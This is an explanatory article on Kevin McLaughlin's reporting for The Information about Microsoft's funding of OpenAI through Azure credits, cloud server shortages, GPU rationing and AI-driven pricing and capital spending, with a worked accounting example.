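# Kevin McLaughlin's reporting on Microsoft, OpenAI and AI infrastructure

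## Kevin McLaughlin's career and what he covered

Kevin McLaughlin covers cloud computing, AI and enterprise software for The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry. Part of his reporting follows how AI labs and cloud providers have come to depend on each other. The labs need enormous amounts of computing power and rent much of it from the cloud providers, which invest in the labs, resell their models and sometimes build rival ones. Microsoft and OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, are the best-known pair.

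McLaughlin started at The Bangkok Post, an English-language daily in Thailand. He later reported for Business 2.0, a magazine about the first dot-com boom and its collapse, and worked as a technical writer for France Telecom's research division. He then covered enterprise technology and cloud computing for 11 years at the trade publication CRN before joining The Information in 2016. *The Information reporter McLaughlin departs* (Roush, 2023) gave this history on 2 September 2023, when he was leaving the site.

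His early headlines at The Information are about cloud providers. The archive lists stories on a hardware executive's departure from Oracle's cloud business, a reorganization at Google Cloud and, with Shai Oster, new Chinese limits on Amazon and Microsoft. One item from the same period is titled "Google's Relentless AI Appetite". He had therefore written about cloud providers for years before he covered the AI labs that rent their servers.

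He returned to The Information as a senior reporter on 28 October 2024; he does not appear to have held an editor's post. Amir Efrati, the site's co-executive editor, announced the return in a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, a business journalism site. Efrati wrote that McLaughlin had uncovered problems with products and data center practices at Amazon Web Services and other cloud providers. He credited McLaughlin with predicting that Slack would find a buyer and that Google Cloud's chief executive would lose the job. He also called him "instrumental in our early coverage of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, alongside Aaron". That is almost certainly Aaron Holmes, who co-wrote The Information's exclusive "Free Rent: OpenAI Deal Shows One Way Microsoft Seeds Its Cloud" with McLaughlin.

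All of this is praise from an employer welcoming a colleague back, and the memo gives no titles or dates for the cloud stories. Efrati did make one claim specific enough to check, that McLaughlin's reporting "forced" the chief executive and executive staff of DataRobot, an AI software startup, to resign.

In a 2022 series for The Information, McLaughlin first reported that five executives had together sold $32 million of their shares after a funding round valued the company at $6.3 billion, while the other 1,200 or so employees had no such chance. None of the five was a founder, and all had been there for a year and a half or less when they sold. He based the story on confidential documents outlining the sales. He next reported, citing a departure memo, that Dan Wright, the chief executive, had resigned. In a third story, he reported that the chief financial officer and three other executives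 were also leaving, citing two people with knowledge of the situation.

DataRobot announced Wright's resignation in a press release. TechTarget's *DataRobot CEO resigns amid turmoil* (2022) linked it to the reports of stock sales and to layoffs. McLaughlin mentioned weak revenue growth alongside staff anger, and he identified only two of the four executives who followed Wright as sellers, so "forced" gives his reporting too much credit. But his stories clearly set off the uproar, and without them nobody outside the company would have had the $32 million figure.

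### What the labs rent, and the 2019 deal

A cloud provider rents out servers in its data centers, by the hour or under multi-year contracts. Customers avoid the cost and delay of building their own data centers, and the provider spreads its hardware costs over many customers. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. Microsoft's cloud business is Azure.

This is a convenience for most customers, but AI labs have less choice. To train a large model, a lab runs thousands of specialized chips together, often for weeks or months, while software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers using a vast amount of data. The chips are mostly GPUs, and Nvidia sells most of them. After training, answering each user's question uses additional chip time.

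Emails and messages made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft give a sense of how much computing was involved. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, went through more than 200 of the documents, which are a partial record because Musk's side picked the exhibits to support his case. OpenAI ran its research on AWS until 2016, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, and then moved to Azure. In June 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

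User demand was just as hard to meet. Early in 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit at 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, summed up the lab's position in his May 2026 testimony in the Musk case. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

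The deal behind most of the later stories dates from 22 July 2019. In a joint press release, Microsoft (2019) said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become the lab's preferred partner for bringing its technology to market. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, where the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together. OpenAI (2019) was more direct about exclusivity, writing that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider".

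OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman signed that second announcement, which said that increasingly powerful AI needed a lot of capital for computing. Building a product was the obvious way to raise the money, but it would have changed OpenAI's focus, so the lab chose to license some of its technology instead. It released ChatGPT a little over three years later. Brockman also called the $1 billion a cash investment, countering speculation that much of it would be Azure services, as SiliconANGLE (2019) reported.

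According to court documents reported by GeekWire, Microsoft also got three things the announcements left out: an option to invest a second billion, a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, and approval rights over major decisions, including changes to the company's structure. Those decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of the total, so it had an effective veto without holding a board seat.

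Microsoft's motives for investing in OpenAI were partly defensive. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had written to Nadella a month earlier that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, noted that if OpenAI succeeded, revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would far exceed any return on the investment itself. Her remark helps explain the subject McLaughlin covered, because OpenAI is both an investment and a customer, and can spend Microsoft's money on Azure.

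Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. He described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. The exclusivity has since ended, and by October 2026 OpenAI was offering its models on all three major American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

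### How to read the archive

The Information lists both signed articles and short items without a byline under McLaughlin's name, and it is easy to credit him with the unsigned items by mistake. A page from about November 2024 includes "Amazon Develops Video AI Model, Hedging Its Reliance on Anthropic", an article labeled as an exclusive and signed by McLaughlin and Anissa Gardizy. (Anthropic is the AI lab that makes Claude.) Just above it is an item on a federal antitrust investigation of Microsoft, with a headline, a one-sentence summary and no byline.

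The signed exclusives are McLaughlin's original reporting. They rely on unnamed people or internal documents, as the DataRobot series did, and readers usually cannot inspect either. A document at least gives a specific number or date, while a person "with knowledge of the situation" may have an interest in how the story comes out. The best test of either is whether later events bore the story out, such as a resignation, a company filing or a contract that the parties announced.

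The short briefs mostly pass on news that was already public. Some report earnings or funding rounds, like the one in The Information on the $450 million that Anthropic raised in 2023. Others summarize another outlet's findings, and the wording tends to show this. For example, a brief in The Information from soon after his return reports that Microsoft "is said to be" looking to replace OpenAI's models in Copilot, its AI assistant. Such a brief is good evidence that a claim was circulating by a certain date, but no evidence that McLaughlin uncovered it.

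Many of McLaughlin's larger stories carry a second name, often Gardizy, Holmes or Jon Victor, and a byline does not show who had the source, who got the document or who wrote the text. The credits also sometimes differ between versions of a story. *Microsoft Eyes Seat on OpenAI's Revamped Board*, the email in which The Information sent subscribers the crisis story by Holmes and Clark, also listed an article on safety disputes at OpenAI under three names, while The Information's website lists four for the same article.

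The paywall generally limits non-subscribers to the headline, the byline and the first two or three paragraphs, which tend to give the main finding and a phrase about its source. Only subscribers can read any company denial or qualification further down, and other outlets' summaries often omit it. The opening is therefore decent evidence of a story's main claim, but weaker evidence of how firmly that claim was made.

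In March 2023, Victor and McLaughlin interviewed Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, for The Information, shortly after Musk had confirmed that he was planning an "anti-woke" alternative to ChatGPT. Critics had complained that the chatbot was inaccurate and leaned to the political left. Brockman conceded that they had a point and that OpenAI had been too slow to let users customize how the chatbot behaved. "We made a mistake," he said. He added that the company did not want an AI biased in any particular direction, and that there were still some lines AIs should never cross. The interview is about as close as McLaughlin's signed work on OpenAI comes to discussing how an AI system should behave, but the opinions in it are Brockman's and don't indicate what either reporter thinks about the risks of AI.

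### The absence and the OpenAI board crisis

McLaughlin was away for almost 14 months. In the third month, on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no board seat and no say in the decision. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

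Over the weekend, Microsoft set up a new subsidiary to take in Altman and anyone who followed him. Shortly after midnight Pacific time on Monday, The Information published a brief reporting Nadella's announcement that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the whole team would cost about $25 billion, according to GeekWire's account of Nadella's deposition. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported from the trial that Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion and denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

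The move to Microsoft never happened, because Altman got his old job back on 21 November with a new board. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with servers but had no vote on its directors, yet Nadella and Scott spent part of that day telling Altman which candidates they could accept. Nadella later testified that he objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, over their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board was free to ignore him, GeekWire reported. How much control this amounted to was one of the disputes at the trial.

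Other reporters covered all this for The Information. Holmes and Clark wrote during the crisis that Microsoft was considering either a board seat or an observer's role without a vote. Microsoft took the observer's role within days, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). Erin Woo, Gardizy and Holmes reported that Murati had assured staff that Microsoft still had confidence in the company. Victor and Efrati reported the resignations of three senior researchers. Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Gardizy and Efrati wrote the article on safety disputes, in which employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a coup. McLaughlin is not credited on any of these articles.

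In a memo that Talking Biz News published a year later, Efrati joked that McLaughlin had merely taken a leave of absence, and wrote that he had kept texting tips to several colleagues while he was away. Bylines don't record tips, so McLaughlin may have helped with the crisis coverage, but the memo isn't enough to credit him with it.

He does not seem to have gone back to the board crisis. The listings from his first months after the return include nothing on it, but they do include stories with Gardizy about Nvidia's claim that it could build a cloud business to rival AWS, and with Victor about what AI means for Salesforce. His later stories in The Information include a solo exclusive on AWS's plan to revamp a key AI service and close a gap with Google. He was still reporting there on 1 April 2026, when he, Julia Hornstein and Palazzolo wrote that a startup that helps developers choose between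 AI models was nearing a $1.3 billion valuation.

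## How Microsoft paid for OpenAI's computing with cloud credits

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had used Azure's servers for three years under the 2019 deal but had brought Azure almost no revenue, according to internal data cited by McLaughlin and Holmes in "Free Rent", in The Information. The deal "included a lot of Azure credits", they explained, so OpenAI could train its models practically for free.

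The article almost certainly dates from early November 2022. In McLaughlin's archive at The Information, it appears between items on two launches from early that month, OpenAI's release of its image generator DALL-E 2 to software developers and Zoom's release of new email and calendar services. When McLaughlin and Holmes wrote the article, OpenAI had tens of millions of dollars in revenue and had not yet released ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November and made the lab famous.

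The article's opening is no more precise than "barely" and "a lot." It gives no dollar figure for what OpenAI paid Azure and no breakdown of the $1 billion investment into cash and credits.

### What a cloud credit is

A cloud credit entitles a customer to use a provider's servers up to a stated dollar value. The provider calculates the bill at its list price or an agreed price, then deducts it from the customer's credits instead of charging money. The customer can't spend the credits with another provider or turn them into cash, and they often expire. Some customers buy credits in advance, while others get them free as a promotion or receive them from a provider that is investing in the company.

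A discount differs from free credits because the customer still pays, only less. OpenAI's old contract with AWS, which provided $50 million of computing for $10 million, was in effect an 80% discount. When that contract came up for renewal in 2016, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, according to emails reported by GeekWire. That deal was much closer to free credits, and it came three years before Microsoft owned any part of OpenAI.

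Companies that provide free computing may want something in return. Altman complained to Musk about Amazon's terms, especially the marketing commitments. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 listed what Microsoft hoped to get from having OpenAI on Azure, including a "halo effect" for its new GPU service and the chance to take a well-known customer from a rival.

A lab can spend a cash investment on salaries, offices or any provider's servers. If an exclusivity agreement limits the lab to renting servers from one provider, all its cloud spending goes back to that provider. A revenue share also sends money from the lab to the provider, but the amount depends on the lab's sales, not on how many servers it uses.

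### An invented example

Suppose a cloud provider buys a stake in a lab for $100 million, paying $40 million in cash and $60 million in credits. Over the next year, the lab spends all the credits on computing with a list price of $60 million. Supplying that computing costs the provider $25 million in electricity, staff and wear on the servers.

Now suppose the provider instead pays the whole $100 million in cash, and the lab, bound by exclusivity, spends $60 million of it on the same servers. The table compares the two deals at year's end, ignoring the lab's other income and spending.

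| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Cash and credits | All cash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash the provider invests | 40 | 100 |
| Cash the lab pays for servers | 0 | 60 |
| Cloud revenue the provider reports from the lab | 0 | 60 |
| Provider's cost of running the servers | 25 | 25 |
| Provider's net outlay | 65 | 65 |
| Computing expense in the lab's accounts | 60 | 60 |
| Cash the lab has left | 40 | 40 |

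The two deals are economically identical. In both, the provider is $65 million out of pocket and holds the same stake, and the lab has the same cash and has used the same servers. But the provider reports $60 million of cloud revenue from one deal and none from the other. Because this difference comes only from how the deals were structured, a lack of revenue is poor evidence that the provider struck a bad deal.

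The zero in the first column assumes that the provider books no revenue when the lab spends credits. The data behind "Free Rent" seems to exclude OpenAI's credits from revenue in this way. US accounting rules can require a company that accepts shares as payment for services to count the shares' value as revenue, so another provider could report revenue from such a deal.

The $25 million figure also depends on the provider having spare servers. If it had to turn away a customer who would have paid the list price, the credits cost it $60 million in lost sales.

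### Cash or credits in 2019?

The example is also hard to reconcile with Brockman's 2019 statement that Microsoft's $1 billion was a cash investment. If OpenAI had received only cash and had used it to pay its Azure bills, Azure would have recorded revenue from OpenAI, but McLaughlin and Holmes found hardly any.

There are a few ways to reconcile the two accounts. Microsoft may have granted credits on top of the cash. Some of the credits may have come from a later investment. GeekWire reported that the companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and did not disclose it until January 2023, so it was still secret when "Free Rent" appeared. Or Brockman may have used "cash" loosely.

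The Musk lawsuit has not settled this, since GeekWire's account of the documents gives no split between cash and credits. The best support for "Free Rent" is an October 2022 story in The Information about new funding talks, in which Holmes and three other colleagues wrote that Microsoft's earlier backing included Azure credits. They cited a person with knowledge of the talks, whereas "Free Rent" cited data. But Holmes worked on both stories, so they are not fully independent.

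### Was the customer win smaller than it looked?

McLaughlin and Holmes wrote that the 2019 deal had "appeared to be a big customer win" for Azure over AWS and Google Cloud. They implied that the win was smaller than it looked, because cloud providers want large customers for the revenue they bring in, and OpenAI brought in hardly any.

This judgment is hard to fault for Azure's sales up to 2022. OpenAI was getting its servers almost free, so the 2019 announcement didn't show what it would pay for them, or that Azure was beating its rivals on price or quality.

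It is harder to conclude that Microsoft got little for its money, mainly because, as McLaughlin and Holmes noted, the deal might pay off as Microsoft sold more OpenAI-powered software to Azure customers. On this view, OpenAI was more a supplier than a customer, and Microsoft's return would come from those software sales rather than from OpenAI's Azure bill.

Microsoft's executives seem to have been judging OpenAI by its sales in 2022. Murati, who then ran applied AI and partnerships at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach that goal to justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion, according to the deposition transcript that GeekWire read.

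Microsoft also wanted OpenAI as a customer for a reason other than revenue. In June 2019, Scott and Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. One of their arguments was that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Google already had one in its own AI research. Within six months of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built their first AI supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, GeekWire reported from the trial.

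The memo was a sales pitch to a board, but Scott and Hood wrote it three years before outsiders were asking why OpenAI paid so little, so it wasn't an excuse made up afterwards. Microsoft had also shown that it would pay only so much for this kind of benefit when it refused the Dota 2 project in 2017. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, agreed at the time that the scale would be good for Azure and that the publicity would help, but wrote, "I won't take a complete bath to do it."

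The best counterargument is Hood's forecast that the real payoff would be Azure revenue. She made this forecast even though she doubted that OpenAI's very high cap on its investors' profits was "terribly constraining". Three years later that revenue had barely started, as "Free Rent" rightly pointed out.

### What OpenAI has paid since

The revenue came after ChatGPT. Holmes and Efrati later wrote in The Information that Microsoft had captured nearly all of OpenAI's spending on servers over three years, which ran to billions of dollars a year. The headline on "Free Rent" described Microsoft as seeding its cloud, which fits fairly well in hindsight, though the credits alone can't explain the revenue. ChatGPT created most of the demand, and exclusivity kept OpenAI from taking that demand to another cloud provider.

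Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified at the Musk trial that the partnership had produced about $9.5 billion in direct revenue through March 2025. This was the first official total. GeekWire noted that, in the same week, The Information reported a total of more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable because The Information counted Copilot sales as well as server rentals and revenue-share payments, and its period ran nine months longer.

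Microsoft then began to disclose its revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, it reported $24.1 billion, according to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site. In the next quarter, which ended on 30 September 2026, the figure was $10 billion. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox, Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, based on the quarterly filing.

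24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) noted that the $10 billion covers both Azure services and OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and that Microsoft does not say how much each contributed. A rough calculation suggests that most of it came from Azure. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, although neither company has confirmed the rate. At 20%, OpenAI would need $50 billion in sales in three months for the revenue share alone to reach $10 billion. GeekWire put its sales for all of 2025 at a little over $20 billion, and although they have surely grown since, they have not grown by that much.

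Azure's total revenue for the same quarter was $33.2 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). OpenAI can therefore account for at most 30% of that total, and somewhat less once the revenue share is subtracted.

The $10 billion figure is only loosely comparable with the 2022 finding, because McLaughlin and Holmes described what OpenAI had brought in as an Azure customer, while the newer figure also includes the revenue share. It appears to leave out what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI-powered software to its own customers, since that money doesn't come from OpenAI. It therefore can't be used to assess the reply in "Free Rent" about software sales. Only a broader count, like The Information's $30 billion, begins to do that. Still, differences in definition can't explain the increase from "barely" any revenue to $10 billion a quarter. Even if half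 of the money were revenue share, OpenAI would be paying Azure about $5 billion a quarter.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past transactions at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. Microsoft would have nothing to collect on a bill covered by credits, so a large part of OpenAI's bill is now due in money. OpenAI may still be using some credits, since Microsoft has not said how OpenAI settles its bills.

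### How much of it is Microsoft's own money?

In the all-cash column of the invented example, the provider reported $60 million in revenue that came from its own money, which raises a doubt about these figures too. Newsquawk's short market note *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* makes this objection to the $24.1 billion, arguing that Microsoft finances some of its own AI revenue because it owns part of OpenAI, its largest AI customer, and has committed capital to it.

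The objection applies only in part to fiscal 2026. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft had given OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, CentrumXP reported. Even if OpenAI had saved all of that since 2019 and spent it at Microsoft in fiscal 2026, it would have covered only about half of the year's $24.1 billion. The rest had to come from OpenAI's customers, its other investors or its lenders. The objection applies much better to the period McLaughlin and Holmes wrote about, when Microsoft was giving OpenAI most of what it needed to use Azure.

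Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending on the partnership, including its investment commitments, Azure infrastructure and hosting, would be more than $100 billion by June 2026, GeekWire reported. His $9.5 billion figure and the $24.1 billion for fiscal 2026 add up to about $34 billion in revenue from OpenAI, only about a third of that spending. The sum leaves out April to June 2025, and the two figures may count different things. The gap between spending and revenue isn't a loss, because data centers last for years and can serve other customers.

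## Server shortages and who gets the capacity

Customers can use credits or cash to buy computing only if the provider has free servers. Providers install hardware months before customers ask for it, and each location has a fixed stock. When the stock runs low, applications already running mostly continue, but new customers may find no servers available. Existing customers who want more may hit a quota, which caps how many servers an account can use in a given area.

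Microsoft set out an order of priority early in the pandemic, when remote work suddenly filled its servers. It monitored police, fire and ambulance dispatch systems and health applications most closely. It limited free offers to save capacity for existing customers and put quotas on some resources for new subscriptions.

Building more data centers is slow because the provider needs land, power, a building and servers, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. A year before McLaughlin's 2022 story, Microsoft had said it was on pace to build 50 to 100 data centers annually. But chips, power supplies and concrete were all hard to get, according to ZDNet's *Azure's capacity limitations are continuing. What can customers do?* Customers were told to give Microsoft six months' notice of any expansion. One consultant suggested turning off auto-scaling. This feature releases idle servers and requests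 them again when traffic rises, but in a shortage the customer may not get them back.

### The 2022 shortage

McLaughlin has the sole byline on the exclusive "Microsoft Cloud Computing System Suffering From Global Shortage." It appeared on or shortly before 1 July 2022, when a reader commented on a Slashdot post (2022) that reused the headline.

McLaughlin reported in The Information that more than two dozen Azure data centers around the world had limited server capacity for customers, citing two Microsoft managers dealing with the problem and an engineer at a major customer. One of the managers said the limits would probably last until early 2023 at more than half a dozen of the data centers, including an important site in central Washington and some in Asia and Europe. The story described Azure as operating in the "yellow zone", with fewer servers available than normal.

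McLaughlin reported on this general server shortage five months before ChatGPT's release. His account began in March 2020, when the rush to remote work caused Azure outages and made some customers wait to launch or update applications. He emphasized that the shortage had lasted more than two years, although Microsoft had presented it as a temporary effect of Azure's growth and heavy use of Teams, its workplace chat and video software.

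It is unclear how much of Azure the count covered, because people in the industry often call a whole region a data center. Microsoft had more than 200 data center buildings at the time, grouped into about 60 regions, so two dozen would be a modest share of Azure if the count was of buildings, but more than a third if it was of regions.

In its statement to DCD's *Microsoft Azure data centers operating with limited server capacity*, Microsoft did not dispute the figures. A spokesperson cited "unprecedented growth" and industry-wide conditions, and said that if limits became necessary, Microsoft would "first restrict trials and internal workloads" so that existing customers could grow. ZDNet received the same statement and reported that officials would not say how limited capacity was.

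Aidan Finn, the consultant who suggested turning off auto-scaling, was unimpressed by the scoop and wrote that he "didn't think that Azure having capacity issues was news", ZDNet reported. Customers already knew about the quotas, but McLaughlin added the scale of the shortage, some of the locations and an expected end date, none of which Microsoft had made public.

Janober, posting for the software startup n8n, wrote in *Azure has run out of compute* that Azure's support staff had promised more capacity in April 2023. The problem seemed to affect only the German region, but moving to another would have been complicated, and n8n expected to stop accepting new users in about 35 days if it got no more servers. This is one forum complaint, but it matches McLaughlin's account of limits in Europe lasting into the new year.

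### Rationing AI hardware in 2023

By March 2023, the hardware that runs AI models was scarce. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and on Thursday 16 March Microsoft announced Office tools that used it. Holmes and McLaughlin wrote "Microsoft Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams" just before the announcement.

Citing three current Microsoft employees, they reported in The Information that the company was short of the servers it needed to run the AI. It was therefore rationing access for some internal teams building other AI tools, so that Bing's new chatbot and the Office tools would have enough. They wrote that the shortage "may be" affecting customers too. At least one customer had described a long wait for the OpenAI software that Microsoft sold through Azure.

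Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly to this story, though it did respond to the one in 2022. TechRadar's *GPT-4's smash success could hamper AI usage for Microsoft's B2B customers* repeated the employees' claims without adding evidence. The best support came three years later, when Nadella testified that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams to OpenAI. The recipient was different, but in both accounts Microsoft's less favored teams lacked computing capacity.

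On this evidence, Microsoft only partly broke its 2022 promise to restrict internal work before customers. It was restricting some internal teams, as it had said it would, but it was also protecting two of its own products while a customer waited.

Microsoft's preference for its own products later became much clearer. According to investingLive (2026), Hood disclosed that Azure could have grown by more than 40% in earlier quarters if it had received all the newly installed GPUs. Microsoft instead divided them between Azure, its Copilot assistants and other internal work. Azure grew 38% in the last quarter of 2025, so the choice visibly slowed its growth. By July 2026, Copilot was getting chips before Azure customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

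Small companies have had the most trouble getting capacity. "Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers", a later exclusive in The Information by Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo, reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to internal teams and larger customers. Startups, including some backed by leading venture capital firms, had to compete for the rest at higher prices. McLaughlin is not credited on that story.

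### Charging by use

A provider can also ration servers by price. Customers on a flat subscription have no reason to limit their use, and the provider pays for every extra request. Holmes and McLaughlin covered Microsoft's move away from flat subscriptions in "Microsoft Pushes Usage-Based Pricing as AI Eats into Cloud Margins". The story almost certainly appeared on 29 April 2026 or soon after, because its opening refers to remarks Nadella made on "Wednesday" about first-quarter results, which matches Microsoft's earnings call that day.

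Traditional software costs very little to run for one more hour, but an AI model uses chip time for every answer. An agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may call the model dozens of times for one request. Heavy use therefore lowers the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service.

The table assumes a subscription of $30 per user per month, Microsoft's price for 365 Copilot according to the Korean site Digital Today. The other figures are invented. Usage triples from the first column to the second. In the third column, the subscription covers the first $6 of computing, and the provider charges $2 for each additional $1 it spends on computing.

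| Per user per month | Light use, flat price | Heavy use, flat price | Heavy use, charged by use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer pays | $30 | $30 | $54 |
| Computing costs the provider | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| Provider keeps | $24 | $12 | $36 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 40% | 67% |

Charging by use shifts the extra cost to the customer, whose bill rises by 80%. The customer then has a reason to drop requests that aren't worth the money, which frees servers for others. The provider earns more dollars than it did with light use, but at a lower margin, so a falling margin doesn't necessarily mean a worse business.

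In The Information, Holmes and McLaughlin wrote that heavier use of AI was dragging down margins in Microsoft's cloud unit, "prompting Microsoft to effectively boost prices". Microsoft's own explanation was largely similar. On the April call, Microsoft (2026) reported a cloud gross margin of 66%, down from a year earlier, and Hood blamed continued investment in AI. For the segment that includes Azure, she also cited increased use of GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. Efficiency gains offset some of the decline.

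As for "prompting", GitHub had announced its new pricing on 27 April, two days before the results. Investors' reaction to the quarter can't have caused it, but the rising cost of use could, and Nadella said on the call that the aim was to "align pricing to actual usage and costs". From 1 June, GitHub customers would draw down a monthly allowance of credits and pay extra once it ran out, Digital Today reported. (These credits are a billing unit for customers, unlike the investment credits that OpenAI received.)

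The early results favored Microsoft. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that GitHub's Copilot revenue had risen more than 60% in a quarter and that business subscriptions were still growing. The cloud margin slipped again, to 65%, although the new billing had applied for only one month of that quarter. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that by October, the number of Copilot customers paying for extra use had grown more than 75% in three months. Hood expected office customers to adopt it more slowly than programmers had.

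Some customers may prefer a predictable bill. Digital Today, citing The Information, noted that Google has been using that argument to sell its office software at a single price per user with AI included.

### OpenAI's complaint and Stargate

OpenAI also had to wait for computing capacity, even though it was Azure's most important AI customer. In October 2024, shortly after OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati reported in The Information that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told some shareholders that Microsoft hadn't supplied computing fast enough. Their source was a person involved in the conversation. Siegler's *OpenAI's Space Race* quoted the story at length. Altman and Friar had also told some employees that OpenAI would do more to secure its own data centers and chips, and it had already arranged a site in Texas with one of Microsoft's rivals. OpenAI's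 contract with Microsoft was exclusive, but a provision allowed such deals.

Friar had an interest in blaming Microsoft, since she was explaining to shareholders why OpenAI needed other suppliers. Still, Nadella's later testimony about scarce computing makes her complaint easy to believe. Microsoft also had reason to be cautious, because a provider that builds everything a lab asks for is left with excess capacity if the lab's forecasts are too high.

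The story came out a few weeks before McLaughlin's return, and he had no byline on it. He also did not break the news of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data center project. Gardizy and Efrati wrote The Information's first story on it in March 2024, during his absence. It described a supercomputer costing as much as $100 billion that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning together.

The Stargate that OpenAI announced in January 2025 was a different venture, with SoftBank, Oracle and others, that planned to spend $500 billion over four years. Microsoft was a technology partner but not one of the initial funders. McLaughlin was back at The Information by then, but that doesn't establish that he wrote its coverage of the announcement.

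### Record spending and continued scarcity

The shortage has since spread back to CPUs, the general-purpose chips that were short in 2022. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in October that Microsoft was restricting new Azure subscriptions in Northern Virginia and Texas, two of its main hubs, and would keep doing so through the first half of 2026. Its unnamed sources said both GPUs and CPUs were short.

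Amazon had a similar shortage. The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* reported that AWS leaders told engineers at a May 2026 meeting to save capacity however they could. One engineer was waiting a few days for servers that used to take a few hours. Agents are a large part of the reason, because they run ordinary software as well as AI models. Intel's chief executive said in April that running AI models took one CPU for every four GPUs, and by July its finance chief said the ratio was approaching one to one.

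AWS disputed that anything had changed, and said it was still meeting "the overwhelming majority" of demand from customers and its own teams. A consultant partly agreed, saying he had seen no shortage of the CPU capacity that customers reserve by contract, only of the discounted spare capacity that AWS can take back at two minutes' notice. One would expect AWS to give contract customers priority in a shortage. Wallstreetcn's *New Trend in Agentic AI* (2026) dates the story to 7 August. The story circulates outside the paywall without a byline, so it can't be credited to McLaughlin.

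The same story reported that Google set up a council of senior executives in 2025 to divide computing capacity among its cloud customers, AI researchers and consumer products.

Spending on new capacity has grown sharply since 2023. In "The Bill Comes Due for Microsoft's AI Push", Holmes reported in The Information that Microsoft's capital spending had passed $10.7 billion in a quarter, then a company record. Bishop reported that it was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, more than four times as much but below the forecast of over $50 billion.

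Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Meta expects to spend up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, $88 billion, for a combined total of up to $828 billion. Of the five companies, only Microsoft generated more cash from its operations than it spent on capital investment in the third quarter.

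These sums overstate the growth in capacity because part of the money pays for higher prices, as Microsoft said in the spring about its own spending. Microsoft now expects to invest about $20 billion less in 2026 than the roughly $190 billion it expected in April, as reported by MarketBeat. Weaker demand doesn't seem to be the cause. Hood said in October that some capacity from outside suppliers would arrive later than planned and that customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call.

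The shortage has therefore not eased, although supply is growing fast. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data center capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and Azure's revenue could hardly have risen 48% in a year without more servers to rent out. But the expected end of the shortage keeps getting later. In July 2025 Hood expected it to last until the end of that year. Insurance Journal's sources extended that to mid-2026, and by April 2026 Microsoft expected it to last through the end of 2026.

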